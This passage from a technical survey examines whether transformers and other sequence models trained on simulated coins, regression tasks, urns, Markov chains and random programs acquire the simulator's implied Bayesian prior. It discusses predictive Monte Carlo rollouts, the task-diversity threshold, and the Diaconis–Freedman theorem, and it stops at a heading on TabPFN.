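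The number of rollouts also limits precision. With a thousand rollouts, the estimated standard deviation of the posterior has a random error of about 0.0015, so the shortfall of 0.002 from truncation would usually go unnoticed. Ten thousand rollouts would reduce the random error to 0.0005, and even a perfect network would then appear not to match Beta(6,28). The fair comparison is with Laplace's rule after the same prompt and the same number of flips. Its distribution has an exact formula, so the comparison adds no random error.

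Any remaining difference is the network's error. The table shows how large this error would be for Laplace's rule shrunk 1% toward one half, the earlier stand-in for a slightly undertrained network. The figures are again hand calculations.

| Quantity | Exact value | Laplace's rule, 450 generated flips | Random error with 1,000 rollouts | Shrunk rule, 450 generated flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.004 | 0.278 |
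| Mean of the posterior after 5 heads in 32 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.002 | 0.184 |
| Standard deviation of that posterior | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.0015 | 0.062 |

The fault is easiest to detect in the posterior mean, where it exceeds four standard errors, but a shift of 0.009 is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. Aswadi and colleagues present their coin result for one training run, as overlaid plots without a numerical distance. The plots are good evidence against a large error, such as the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. That prior's cumulative probabilities differ from the uniform prior's by up to 0.105, while chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 0.043 with 1,000 rollouts. The plots don't rule out an error of the size in the table. Fortini and colleagues trained separate coin transformers for 600 and 50,000 steps, and found a visible bias in the drift of the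 one trained for 600.

### Is comparing predictions fragile?

Aswadi and colleagues consider earlier studies' comparisons of predictions fragile, and they show why with a two-input regression example. The response is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ plus noise, and the only observation is a response of 1 at the input $(1,1)$. This suggests that the two coefficients add up to about 1, but doesn't determine their individual values.

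They compute the posterior under a Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior. The Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single peak at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Under the spike-and-slab prior, each coefficient is either negligible or drawn from a wide distribution, so the posterior favours explanations in which one coefficient accounts for nearly all of the output. This prior is symmetric between the coefficients, so the posterior mean is also $(0.5, 0.5)$. At the new input $(1,-1)$, both posteriors give a mean prediction of 0, but the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

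The example shows a problem with comparing only mean predictions, as the earlier regression studies did. Comparing whole predictive distributions would avoid it, since they clearly differ at this input. This doesn't help with coins, because a single number, the posterior mean of the bias, determines the distribution of the next flip. Aswadi and colleagues make this point for categorical data in general, where different posteriors give the same predictions on a sequence if their means agree at every step.

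By de Finetti's theorem, such agreement cannot continue forever. An exchangeable predictor's predictions at every history determine its prior. For coins, the predictions along a single infinite sequence of flips are enough, as long as the predictor never gives the next flip in that sequence probability zero. The probabilities it gives to the first $n$ flips multiply to the prior's average of a polynomial of degree $n$ in the coin's bias. Polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of each, can be combined into any other polynomial, so their averages determine all the moments of the prior and therefore the prior itself. The predictions for a 32-flip prompt determine only the first 32 moments, and only if the network is exactly exchangeable.

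Rollouts are sampled from the predictive rule, so they contain no information beyond it. But 1,000 rollouts cover many histories without anyone having to choose them. In the same paper's urn experiments, rollouts showed a shift from one prior to another that did not appear in a comparison of predictions over 16 draws.

When the reference is known and the history is well chosen, however, comparing predictions can take less compute and be more sensitive. After 450 heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 0.0022, and the shrunk rule gives it 0.0072. One evaluation of the network would reveal that threefold difference, whereas 450,000 evaluations in rollouts from an empty prompt yield a gap of 2.7 standard errors. The stronger argument for predictive Monte Carlo is that it doesn't require a list of candidate priors. It outputs a distribution, which may be one that nobody thought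 to compare with the network.

### What a match certifies

Aswadi and colleagues did not check that their networks' predictions converge as the method requires. They argue that the check is unnecessary because agreement with a known reference "itself certifies" the output. They are right about the distribution of the fractions, but the fractions alone give little information about the order of the flips.

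A predictor could always produce all its heads before any tails. After $h$ heads and no tails, it would give another head probability $(450-h)/(451-h)$, and after the first tail it would predict tails with certainty. Every head count from 0 to 450 would then be equally likely in a 450-flip rollout, as under Laplace's rule. But after three heads, this predictor would give a fourth head probability 447/448, while the correct probability is 4/5.

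The posterior rollouts would reveal it, because every rollout from the prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails would end with 5 heads in 482 flips. The match after nine different prompts is therefore much better evidence of Bayesian updating than the match with the uniform prior alone, though it covers only prompts of 32 flips and rollouts of 450.

If nobody knows the correct prior, the histogram from the rollouts can't be checked against it. Rollouts produce a histogram whether or not the predictor has an implied prior, because every finite sequence of flips has a fraction of heads. Aswadi and colleagues had this problem with a regression network. For prompts from tasks outside its training pool, the rollouts matched neither reference posterior, and the researchers could not determine whether the network had a different posterior or the method had failed.

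One check doesn't require a known prior. If the fractions come from an implied prior, applying Bayes' rule to them should reproduce the network's predictions. For example, the probability of a second head after a first should equal the average squared fraction divided by the average fraction, which is 2/3 for uniform fractions. The heads-first predictor fails because it gives the second head a probability of 449/450. The shrunk rule would usually pass, even though its fraction of heads would always converge to one half in an infinite rollout. Its 450-flip fractions imply a probability of 0.655 and it predicts 0.665, a difference not much larger than the random error of 0.008 from 1,000 rollouts.

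## Regression with a finite pool of training tasks: which prior does the network take on?

In the coin experiments, the simulator drew a new bias for every sequence. Suppose instead that it draws a pool of tasks once and generates every training sequence from a task in that pool. The generating prior is then uniform over the pool, and the population prior is the distribution the pool was drawn from. By the proof above, a predictor with zero excess log loss would have the generating prior as its implied prior. But transformers trained on large enough pools end up closer to the population prior, even though this raises their training loss.

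Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. Each latent task is a weight vector $w$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each entry. Each observation pairs an input vector $x$ with a response $y = w\cdot x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The network receives some of these pairs and predicts the response to the next input. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to the task from the examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

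Both priors have exact Bayes predictors, and both predictors estimate $w$ and multiply it by the new input. For a pool $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, the estimate is an average weighted by how well each member fits the pairs so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\sum_m e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(m)}}{\sum_m e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S_m=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(m)}\cdot x_j\big)^2.$$

For the Gaussian population prior, the estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull toward zero:

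$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs.

With a single input, $w$ is a slope. If the pool contains two slopes, 0.5 and −1.2, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only observation is $x=1$, $y=1$, then the squared misfits are 0.25 and 4.84. The weights are $e^{-0.5}=0.607$ and $e^{-9.68}=0.00006$, so the weighted average of the pool is about 0.50. Ridge regression gives $1/(1+0.25)=0.80$. If the same observation occurred ten times, ridge regression would give 0.98, but the pool average would still be 0.50, because that is the slope in the pool closest to 1.

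Which estimate is better depends on where the slope came from. The table gives the expected squared error in the slope after one observation at $x=1$, calculated by hand for this example.

| Predictor | Slope drawn from the pool | New slope drawn from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Pool average | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Ridge regression | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Training only ever tests the network on slopes from the pool, so the training loss favours the pool average.

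### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) discovered that networks depart from this optimum, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on squared error for 500,000 steps, using eight-dimensional inputs, noise variance 0.25 and up to 16 pairs per sequence. They generated each sequence from a weight vector in the pool, with fresh inputs and noise.

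With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the pool average, so it did well on pool tasks and badly on new ones. As the pool grew larger, the network's predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the pool average did. They were then more accurate than the pool average on new tasks but less accurate on the training distribution.

To test whether more training pulls the network back to the pool average, Raventós and colleagues raised the number of sequences per task, first with larger batches and then with more steps. With pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the network away from ridge. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the network closer to ridge, on both new tasks and pool tasks. They call the pool size where the effect reverses, here between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the task-diversity threshold. For a smaller, four-layer network, the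 threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

Even with 32,768 tasks in the pool, the pool average was clearly worse than ridge on new tasks. In eight dimensions, halving the typical distance from a new task to the nearest task in the pool takes 256 times as many tasks. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

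The network also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the pool predictor, so an approximate memory of the pool does not explain its performance. Raventós and colleagues made this version by replacing each task with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. When they drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold learned the best estimator for that distribution rather than ridge regression.

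Lack of exposure is not an obvious explanation either. At a batch size of 256, a network trained on 32,768 tasks sees about 3,900 sequences from each. Storing the pool would take 262,144 numbers, and a transformer of this size has about 1.6 million weights. The architecture can also approximate ridge regression. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs attention layers that compute the predictive mean and variance under a Gaussian process prior, with an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. A Gaussian prior on the regression weights is a special case.

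The effect may not require a full transformer. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses a simplified linear version and finds that its shortfall on new tasks shrinks with pool size at a very different rate from the shortfall of the pool average.

### Toward the population and back again

Below the threshold, the network's behaviour also depends on when training stops. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that for some pool sizes a network first fits the population, then loses this ability as it fits the pool, which the paper calls "forgetting". Fully trained networks agreed with the pool average for pools of up to 64 tasks and with ridge for pools of 4,096 or more. Forgetting occurred at the pool sizes in between, where fully trained networks were in transition.

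Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the reversal in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using checkpoints from two-layer transformers trained on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge and then rose to that of the pool average. With 362 or more, the error fell to that of ridge and stayed there. With 182 or 256, it ended between the two.

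This threshold is about one hundredth of the one Raventós and colleagues found for their larger network, also with eight inputs. The studies differ in architecture, noise and training, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine which prior a network learns.

### Loss against complexity

Why would training pass through a solution with a higher loss? Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics. When one fits a neural network by Bayes' rule to $n$ samples, the posterior prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

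$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple, less accurate solution can be ahead early on and lose later. For example, suppose the pool predictor's loss is lower by 0.001 and its $\lambda$ is higher by 20. The simple solution stays ahead until about 250,000 samples. If the loss advantage is only 0.0001, as it might be for a larger pool, it stays ahead until about 3 million.

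The measurements partly support this. Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for fully trained networks and found that it rises with pool size, passing the value for ridge at about the pool sizes where the reversal begins. But it levels off above 32 tasks, which they take as a sign that the networks may not have learned the pool predictor completely. The Bayesian formula is also only an analogy, because they trained the networks by gradient descent. The formula implies that every network should eventually switch from ridge to the pool predictor, but the networks above the threshold did not. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

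Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a formula for the network's predictions. They describe the network as a weighted average of the pool predictor and the population predictor. The weight on the pool predictor after $N$ training steps is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{pool}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{pop}}^{\beta}\big).$$

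Here $\Delta L$ is the pool predictor's advantage in training loss. The two $K$ terms are the predictors' complexities, each estimated as the size of the smallest file obtained by compressing that predictor's code and data. The pool predictor has to include every task, so its file grows with the pool. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were fitted to the networks' predictions.

Across many combinations of network width, prompt length and task dimension, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. It did about as well on draws from urns, another task where both Bayes predictors are known. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula accommodates through a fitted complexity penalty that fell as width increased. Raventós and colleagues had also found that making their small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, while weight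 decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered it. The formula's good fit applies to sequences from pool tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks to future work.

The formula suggests that a network above the threshold may instead be one whose training ended before the two predictors reached equal weight. They have equal weight when $\eta=0$, and solving for $N$ gives a crossover time proportional to $\Delta L^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the loss advantage would quadruple the crossover time, and the greater complexity of a larger pool would increase it further.

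Raventós and colleagues had argued against this. They extended training of the small network to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. For pools of up to about a thousand tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge grew as $M^{0.47}$, but with larger pools the network was still approaching ridge when training ended, well past the step that trend implied. They took the break in the trend as evidence of a different learning process above the threshold. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks kept drifting slowly toward the pool predictor even with many tasks. At their two largest observed crossovers, the drift was slower than the formula predicts, so it is risky to extrapolate the formula to a crossover that no one has observed. A finite run can't show that a network would never move back toward the pool predictor. In practice, the prior the network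 takes on depends on the training budget as well as the pool.

### In what sense is the network non-Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" to mean that the network isn't the Bayes predictor for its generating prior. Ridge regression is still a Bayes predictor, but for the Gaussian population. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore reply that the useful question is under what assumptions the network is Bayesian. They add that the population predictor can be the Bayesian choice for a learner that starts out favouring simple predictors, even though that predictor doesn't minimise the training loss.

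The two positions are compatible, but the reply is easy to take too far. Calling a network Bayesian under some prior is not very informative unless one names the prior and checks it on predictions that were not used to choose it. Above the threshold, the population prior passes that test quite well, since it was specified in advance and works on new tasks.

If the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues correctly describes a network in the transition region, that network has no exact prior. The formula's weight on each predictor depends on the pool and the training but not on the prompt, whereas under a true mixture of two priors the weights would change with the observations. Suppose the pool contains only a fair coin, the population prior is uniform, and the two predictors have fixed weights of one half. The combined rule assigns heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.109 and heads-tails-heads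 0.104. It therefore isn't exchangeable, since any prior over the coin's bias would give both sequences the same probability. The rule is Laplace's rule shrunk halfway toward one half, and in every long rollout the fraction of heads approaches one half. A prior that gave half its probability to the fair coin and half to the uniform distribution would produce that limit in only half the rollouts.

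A more basic limitation is that the regression networks of Raventós, Carroll and Wurgaft output a single number for each response and so define no distribution over sequences. They therefore have no implied prior in the sense used here, though their predictions resemble the means of one predictor or the other.

### Sampling the prior: regression and urns

Aswadi and colleagues removed this limitation by training regression networks to output a probability for each of 256 ranges of the response. They trained one network for each number of tasks, using every power of two from 1 to 65,536, again with eight inputs and noise variance 0.25. In each rollout, they drew each input from a Gaussian and sampled its response from the network, then fitted $w$ to all the pairs by least squares.

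At $M=8$, 3,000 rollouts without a prompt closely matched the pool. Each rollout had 56 pairs, so even weights fitted to a perfect network's rollouts would scatter around the pool's values with a standard deviation of about 0.07 per entry, compared with 1 for the population. After a prompt of eight pairs from a pool task, the rollouts also matched the pool posterior.

For large pools, the prior can't show which reference the network follows, because the references become too similar. Aswadi and colleagues compared distributions by squared energy distance, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. By hand calculation, this distance averages about $3.9/M$ between the Gaussian and a random pool of $M$ draws from it. That is 0.48 for 8 tasks and 0.001 for 4,096, and the latter is about the size of the random error from 3,000 rollouts.

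The posterior separates the two references much better. After eight pairs, the pool posterior usually concentrates on one or a few members, while the Gaussian posterior is still spread over a continuous range of tasks. As $M$ grew, the networks' posterior samples moved from the pool posterior toward the Gaussian one, whether the prompt came from a pool task or a new one. At $M=32$, the samples first approached the Gaussian posterior during training and later moved toward the pool's. The threshold and the reversal therefore appear in distributions over tasks as well as in mean predictions. The exact pool sizes are uncertain because there was only one training run per pool size.

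The urn experiment gave similar results. Each latent task was a set of proportions for 12 colours, drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, and the pools held 1 to 4,096 urns. With a pool of $M=8$ urns, the rollouts matched the pool when there was no prompt and matched its posterior after 16 draws from a pool urn. They also matched the posterior after 16 draws from a new urn, so the network had treated the new urn as one of the eight in the pool. As the pools grew, the posterior samples shifted toward the population prior, and at $M=32$ they reversed direction during training.

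Regression differed only in the unexplained mismatch mentioned earlier. At $M=8$, when the prompt came from a new weight vector, the samples matched neither reference posterior, so either the network had some other posterior or the method failed.

Bayes' rule doesn't settle this, because 3,000 rollouts can't rule out a small amount of prior probability on tasks outside the pool. If the implied prior is exactly the pool, the posterior after any prompt must be a reweighting of the same eight tasks, and the prompted samples did not fit any such reweighting. But a prior that put one billionth of its probability on other tasks would produce the same histogram without a prompt. A prompt from a new weight vector fits every pool member so badly that Bayes' rule would then move nearly all the probability to those other tasks. The posterior would depend on the shape of a part of the prior that the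 rollouts never sampled.

The mismatch could equally well reflect a failure of the method, since every completed rollout yields a least-squares fit whether or not the method works. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the drift in the network's predictions. This takes little computation for a coin, but Aswadi and colleagues know of no computationally practical test for trained transformers in general.

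Such prompts were rare in training, which may explain why regression gave this trouble and the urns did not. On average, the log-likelihood of eight pairs from a new weight vector is 256 nats lower under a given pool member than under the vector that produced them. For 16 draws from a new urn, the gap is 15 nats. Both figures are hand calculations, and both gaps would be smaller for the nearest pool member. Still, the regression network almost certainly never saw anything like its unfamiliar prompts, so its training loss put practically no constraint on how it handled them.

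### When the mismatch helps

Shifting from the pool toward the population improves predictions when enough future tasks are new. In the two-slope example, ridge has the lower average error once more than about 30% of the slopes come from the population instead of the pool. If every future task comes from the pool, the shift only adds error. If the pool is so large that the two predictors agree, the shift makes no difference.

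A departure from the generating prior also helps only if it brings the network's prior closer to the population of tasks. The undertrained coin network in the earlier example improved by luck. The regression networks were more likely to improve because their pools were random samples from the population, and a simple distribution that fits such a pool will usually resemble the population too. If the pool had been biased, say by keeping only positive slopes, the same preference for simplicity could have produced a smooth prior with the same bias.

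Someone who can sample the population can avoid the mismatch by drawing a new task for every sequence, which makes the population the generating prior. With a fixed pool, the training loss is a poor guide to performance on new tasks, because memorising the pool lowers it. The error on tasks held out from the pool would show the reversal as it happens, and one could stop training there. Raventós and colleagues found that, below the threshold, adding more sequences from the same tasks hurt performance on new tasks, and they recommend increasing the number of tasks along with the amount of data.

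## Markov chains, switching sources and random programs: priors when order matters

Reordering coin flips, draws from an urn or regression pairs doesn't change their probability, and de Finetti's theorem depends on this. In many other sequences, order does affect probability. If wet days tend to follow wet days, for example, three wet days in a row are more likely than three scattered ones. A similar theorem for Markov chains still gives a prior from a predictor's law. But for coins that change bias and for random programs, the simulator's prior can remain undetermined even when a predictor matches the simulator's law exactly.

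### Counting transitions instead of outcomes

A Markov chain moves between states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Its latent task is a transition matrix, with one row of probabilities for each current state. Suppose a simulator generates chains with two states, A and B, drawing the probabilities of moving from A to B and from B to A independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each row is then like a separate coin with a uniform prior, so Laplace's rule applies to each. If $b$ of the $n$ transitions out of A so far went to B, the next transition out of A goes to B with probability $(b+1)/(n+2)$.

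The table gives the probabilities of three sequences that start in A. All three contain three As and two Bs.

| Sequence | Transitions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AABAB | A→A once, A→B twice, B→A once | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24 |
| ABAAB | A→A once, A→B twice, B→A once | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24 |
| ABBAA | one transition of each kind | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36 |

A law is Markov exchangeable if any two sequences with the same first state and the same transition counts have the same probability. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem in 1980. As *Proof of the Diaconis--Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) summarises it, every recurrent process with this symmetry is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains. For a fixed first state $y_1$, there is a distribution $\pi$ over transition matrices $\theta$ such that

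$$Q(y_{1:n}) = \int \prod_{i=2}^{n} \theta_{y_{i-1},\,y_i}\; d\pi(\theta).$$

*Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) outlines why a Markov exchangeable sequence that keeps returning to its first state is a mixture of Markov chains. Cutting the sequence at each return turns ABBAABA… into the blocks ABB, A, AB and so on. Swapping two blocks leaves all the transition counts unchanged, so the blocks are exchangeable and, by de Finetti's theorem, a mixture of independent, identically distributed blocks. A Markov exchangeable sequence made of such blocks is a Markov chain.

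The process is recurrent if it returns to its first state infinitely often with probability one. Without this condition the theorem can fail. For example, a process that always visits A exactly three times and then stays in B forever is Markov exchangeable, because no other sequence has the same first state and transition counts. But no mixture of Markov chains produces it, since a chain has the same chance of leaving A after every visit.

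One estimates each transition probability from a rollout by dividing the number of times that transition occurs by the total number of transitions out of its starting state. If 60 of 300 transitions out of A go to B, and 60 of 100 transitions out of B go to A, the estimates are 0.2 and 0.6. The fraction of time spent in A does not determine these probabilities, because a chain with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3 also spends 75% of its time there. Recovering every row of the matrix requires the rollout to keep visiting every state, so Aswadi and colleagues state the recurrence condition for all states. A network whose rollouts got stuck repeating one state would violate it.

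The martingale test used on coins doesn't work for Markov chains. In the chain just estimated, B has probability 0.2 after an A and 0.4 after a B. From A, the average prediction one step later is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, not 0.2, so even a perfect predictor fails the test. Statisticians have a weaker set of conditions for exchangeable data, but Aswadi and colleagues know of no equivalent for Markov chains. A simple check is still possible, because a Markov exchangeable network must make the same prediction after AABAB as after ABAAB.

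### Rollouts from a network trained on Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues applied predictive Monte Carlo to Markov chains with ten states. Each transition matrix has 90 free parameters, nine in each of ten rows. They drew every row uniformly from all distributions over ten states. They trained one transformer for each pool size, from 4 to 2,048 matrices. Each sequence was 1,024 states long, and each transformer had two layers and about 100,000 weights.

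With a pool of four matrices, 1,024 rollouts from an empty prompt approximately matched the pool. When the prompt contained eight states from a chain in the pool, the rollouts approximately matched the pool posterior, and eight states from a new chain gave a similar result. With larger pools, the posterior samples were further from the pool posterior and closer to the posterior under the population prior. With eight matrices, the samples moved toward the population posterior early in training and toward the pool posterior later, as in regression.

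All these matches were looser than for urns. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that 90 parameters are harder to recover than the urn's 11, and that the network has to track them with about as many weights as the urn network had. They also mention that their reference posteriors ignore the first state, which carries information about the matrix because the simulator draws it from the chain's long-run distribution. Suppose a pool contains two equally likely chains, one that spends 75% of its time in state A and one that spends 25%. A first state of A should raise the probability of the first chain from 1/2 to 3/4, but a reference that ignores the first state leaves it at 1/2. This omission could matter with prompts of only eight states, but it can't explain a loose match from an empty prompt.

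The matrix estimator is another likely cause of the mismatch. Each rollout had 400 steps, so it visited a typical state about 40 times. The estimator added one to every transition count to keep the rows of rarely visited states usable. By hand calculation, a transition with true probability 0.30 has an average estimate of (12+1)/(40+10) = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For an urn colour with the same probability, 255 draws give an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.03. Even a perfect network would therefore match its pool less closely for Markov chains than for urns. Applying the same estimator to 400-step sequences from the simulator would show how much of the mismatch comes from the network.

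### Coins that change bias

Before anyone sampled a transformer's prior, researchers tested trained networks by comparing their losses with those of exact Bayesian predictors. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* for coins whose bias changes at unannounced points. The latent task consists of the switching points and the coin's bias in each segment.

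One of their simulators splits a 256-flip sequence at its midpoint with probability 1/2, then does the same to each resulting half, and so on. It draws each segment's bias from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. The exact predictor for this source, partition tree weighting, averages over every way the simulator could have split the sequence. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the sequence's length, but their recursive structure allows the average to be computed efficiently. A second simulator uses a different prior over switching points. Its exact predictor, LIN, averages over every possible set of switching points.

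Genewein and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each from ten random starting points, and measured their loss on 10,000 sequences. On the simulator used in training, the best run of every architecture had a loss close to the exact predictor's, except that the plain recurrent network was slightly worse on the midpoint source. On the LIN source, every run matched the exact predictor's loss almost exactly.

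They then drew segment lengths uniformly at random, which neither training simulator did. The networks trained on the LIN source had nearly the same loss as the LIN predictor. Those trained on the midpoint source did slightly better than partition tree weighting, but the advantage was smaller for networks that had matched that predictor more closely in training. This is better evidence than the training loss alone that the networks had learned their simulators' assumptions, including ones that were wrong for the new data. On sequences of up to 4,096 flips, performance fell for every architecture, partly because the midpoint prior depends on the sequence length.

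Even zero excess loss can't establish a prior over biases and switching points, because different priors can produce the same distribution over sequences. In the extreme case, a simulator that draws a new bias for every flip produces a sequence of fair coin flips whether it draws the biases uniformly, draws them from Beta(1/2, 1/2), or always sets them to 1/2. Genewein and colleagues also trained on a source that switches every 20 flips. The distribution of its sequences depends only on the first 20 moments of the bias distribution. Longer rollouts would contain more segments but could not determine the higher moments.

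### Random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses a much wider generating prior, a distribution over computer programs. The latent task is a program, and the sequence is the program's output. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits prior probability $2^{-\ell}$, discards every program whose output contradicts the data, and averages the predictions of the rest.

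Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs could have produced them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints the same eight symbols and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^4=16$ times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17. Solomonoff proved that if a computable source generates the data, the expected squared prediction errors sum to at most $K\ln 2$ over an infinite sequence, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source.

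No computer can do the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without printing anything more. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore sampled programs in a small language with seven instructions and stopped each after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. This gives a computable approximation to the ideal prior, but they still could not compute its exact posterior.

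Instead, they compared the networks with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. To get the bound, they took the program that produced each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and computed the prior probability of what remained. All the networks beat the bound, even though they weren't given the program. But beating an upper bound doesn't show that a network's loss is close to the ideal. If eight different 10-bit programs print the same sequence, and no others do, the sequence has probability $8\times2^{-10}$ and the ideal loss is 7 bits. The bound based on one program is 10 bits, so a network with a loss of 9 bits would beat the bound but still be 2 bits worse than the ideal.

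They did have an exact reference for a simpler source, binary sequences in which the number of past symbols that affect the next one varies with the context. The largest transformer matched the optimal predictor on sequences of the trained length, 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best.

Rollouts could not recover a prior over programs even from a perfect network, because two programs that print the same infinite sequence can't be told apart from their output. A theorem in the same paper also shows that, under mild conditions, changing the distribution over programs has the same effect on the output as keeping the coin-flip prior and changing the programming language. The law over sequences therefore determines only the probabilities of the programs' outputs, not which programs had high prior probability.

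### Newer tests with computable references

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, designed a large family of sources for which one can compute the exact posterior. Their benchmark, MetaHMM, contains about 12,000 hidden Markov models. In each model, an unobserved Markov chain moves between states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the visible symbols. The models share building blocks, so a short sequence of symbols is usually compatible with many of them.

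Gagnon and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes on sequences of 200 symbols and compared their predictions with the exact ones at every position. The predictions agreed at the very start, diverged over the next symbols, and then slowly converged. The early error was smaller in larger networks but present at every size. Training on more short sequences didn't significantly reduce it.

This error matters more for the prior than its share of the total loss suggests. Once a long sequence has identified the hidden Markov model, the prior hardly affects the predictions. The networks were therefore least accurate at the early positions, where the prior matters most, and an average over 200 positions would largely hide this error. A rollout from an empty prompt also starts at these positions, and an early error can steer it toward a different model.

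Their explanation is that a transformer spends about the same computation on every symbol, even though averaging over many plausible models requires more computation. To test a remedy, they trained a separate component to sample a summary of the latent task, then averaged the predictions across samples. This improved the smallest network, but the largest did better without it, so the explanation remains tentative.

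Feder and Urbanke's *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tested whether exact Bayesian prediction also forecasts how a network behaves outside its training conditions. In one source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of states from two independent eight-state chains. A predictor that uses this structure must learn 112 transition probabilities, compared with 4,032 for an unrestricted 64-state chain. In another source, all rows of the transition matrix share an unknown preference for certain tokens, so transitions out of one state carry information about transitions out of the other states.

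The table compares some of their networks with the exact predictor, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). Regret is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the transition matrix.

| Test | Exact Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss saved over 256 flips by knowing that a coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8, instead of assuming a uniform prior | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Regret per token after 1,024 tokens, with the pair labels scrambled | 2.299 | 2.309 |
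| Added regret per token when both chains change partway through the sequence | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Gain per token from using token order, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The first row compares networks trained on the two coin priors and gives the most direct evidence on whether a network has learned its prior. Scrambling the labels or changing the chains puts the sequence outside the generating prior, so the exact predictor also does badly, and a faithful copy should do equally badly. In the third row, the exact figure is twice the effect of changing one chain. This result is less specific than it looks because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that handles the two chains separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling.

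Capacity had a large effect when the network also had to infer which tokens belonged together. In this version, the simulator randomly grouped 16 tokens into new pairs for every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor whose prior treats the source as an unrestricted 16-state chain with no pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, against 0.038 for the exact predictor.

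Even a gap that small doesn't show that the priors match. If an excess of 0.0024 bits per token persisted over 1,024 tokens, it would add up to 1.7 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would guarantee only that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 0.92. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

Their Markov sources meet the conditions of the Diaconis–Freedman theorem, so one could in principle infer the networks' priors over transition matrices from rollouts. But with 64 tokens, a 1,024-step rollout visits each state only about 16 times, too few to estimate a row of 64 probabilities. Fitting two eight-state chains instead would give about 128 visits per state, but would assume the structure the rollouts were meant to test.

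## TabPFN: testing whether a deployed predictor has an implied prior at all

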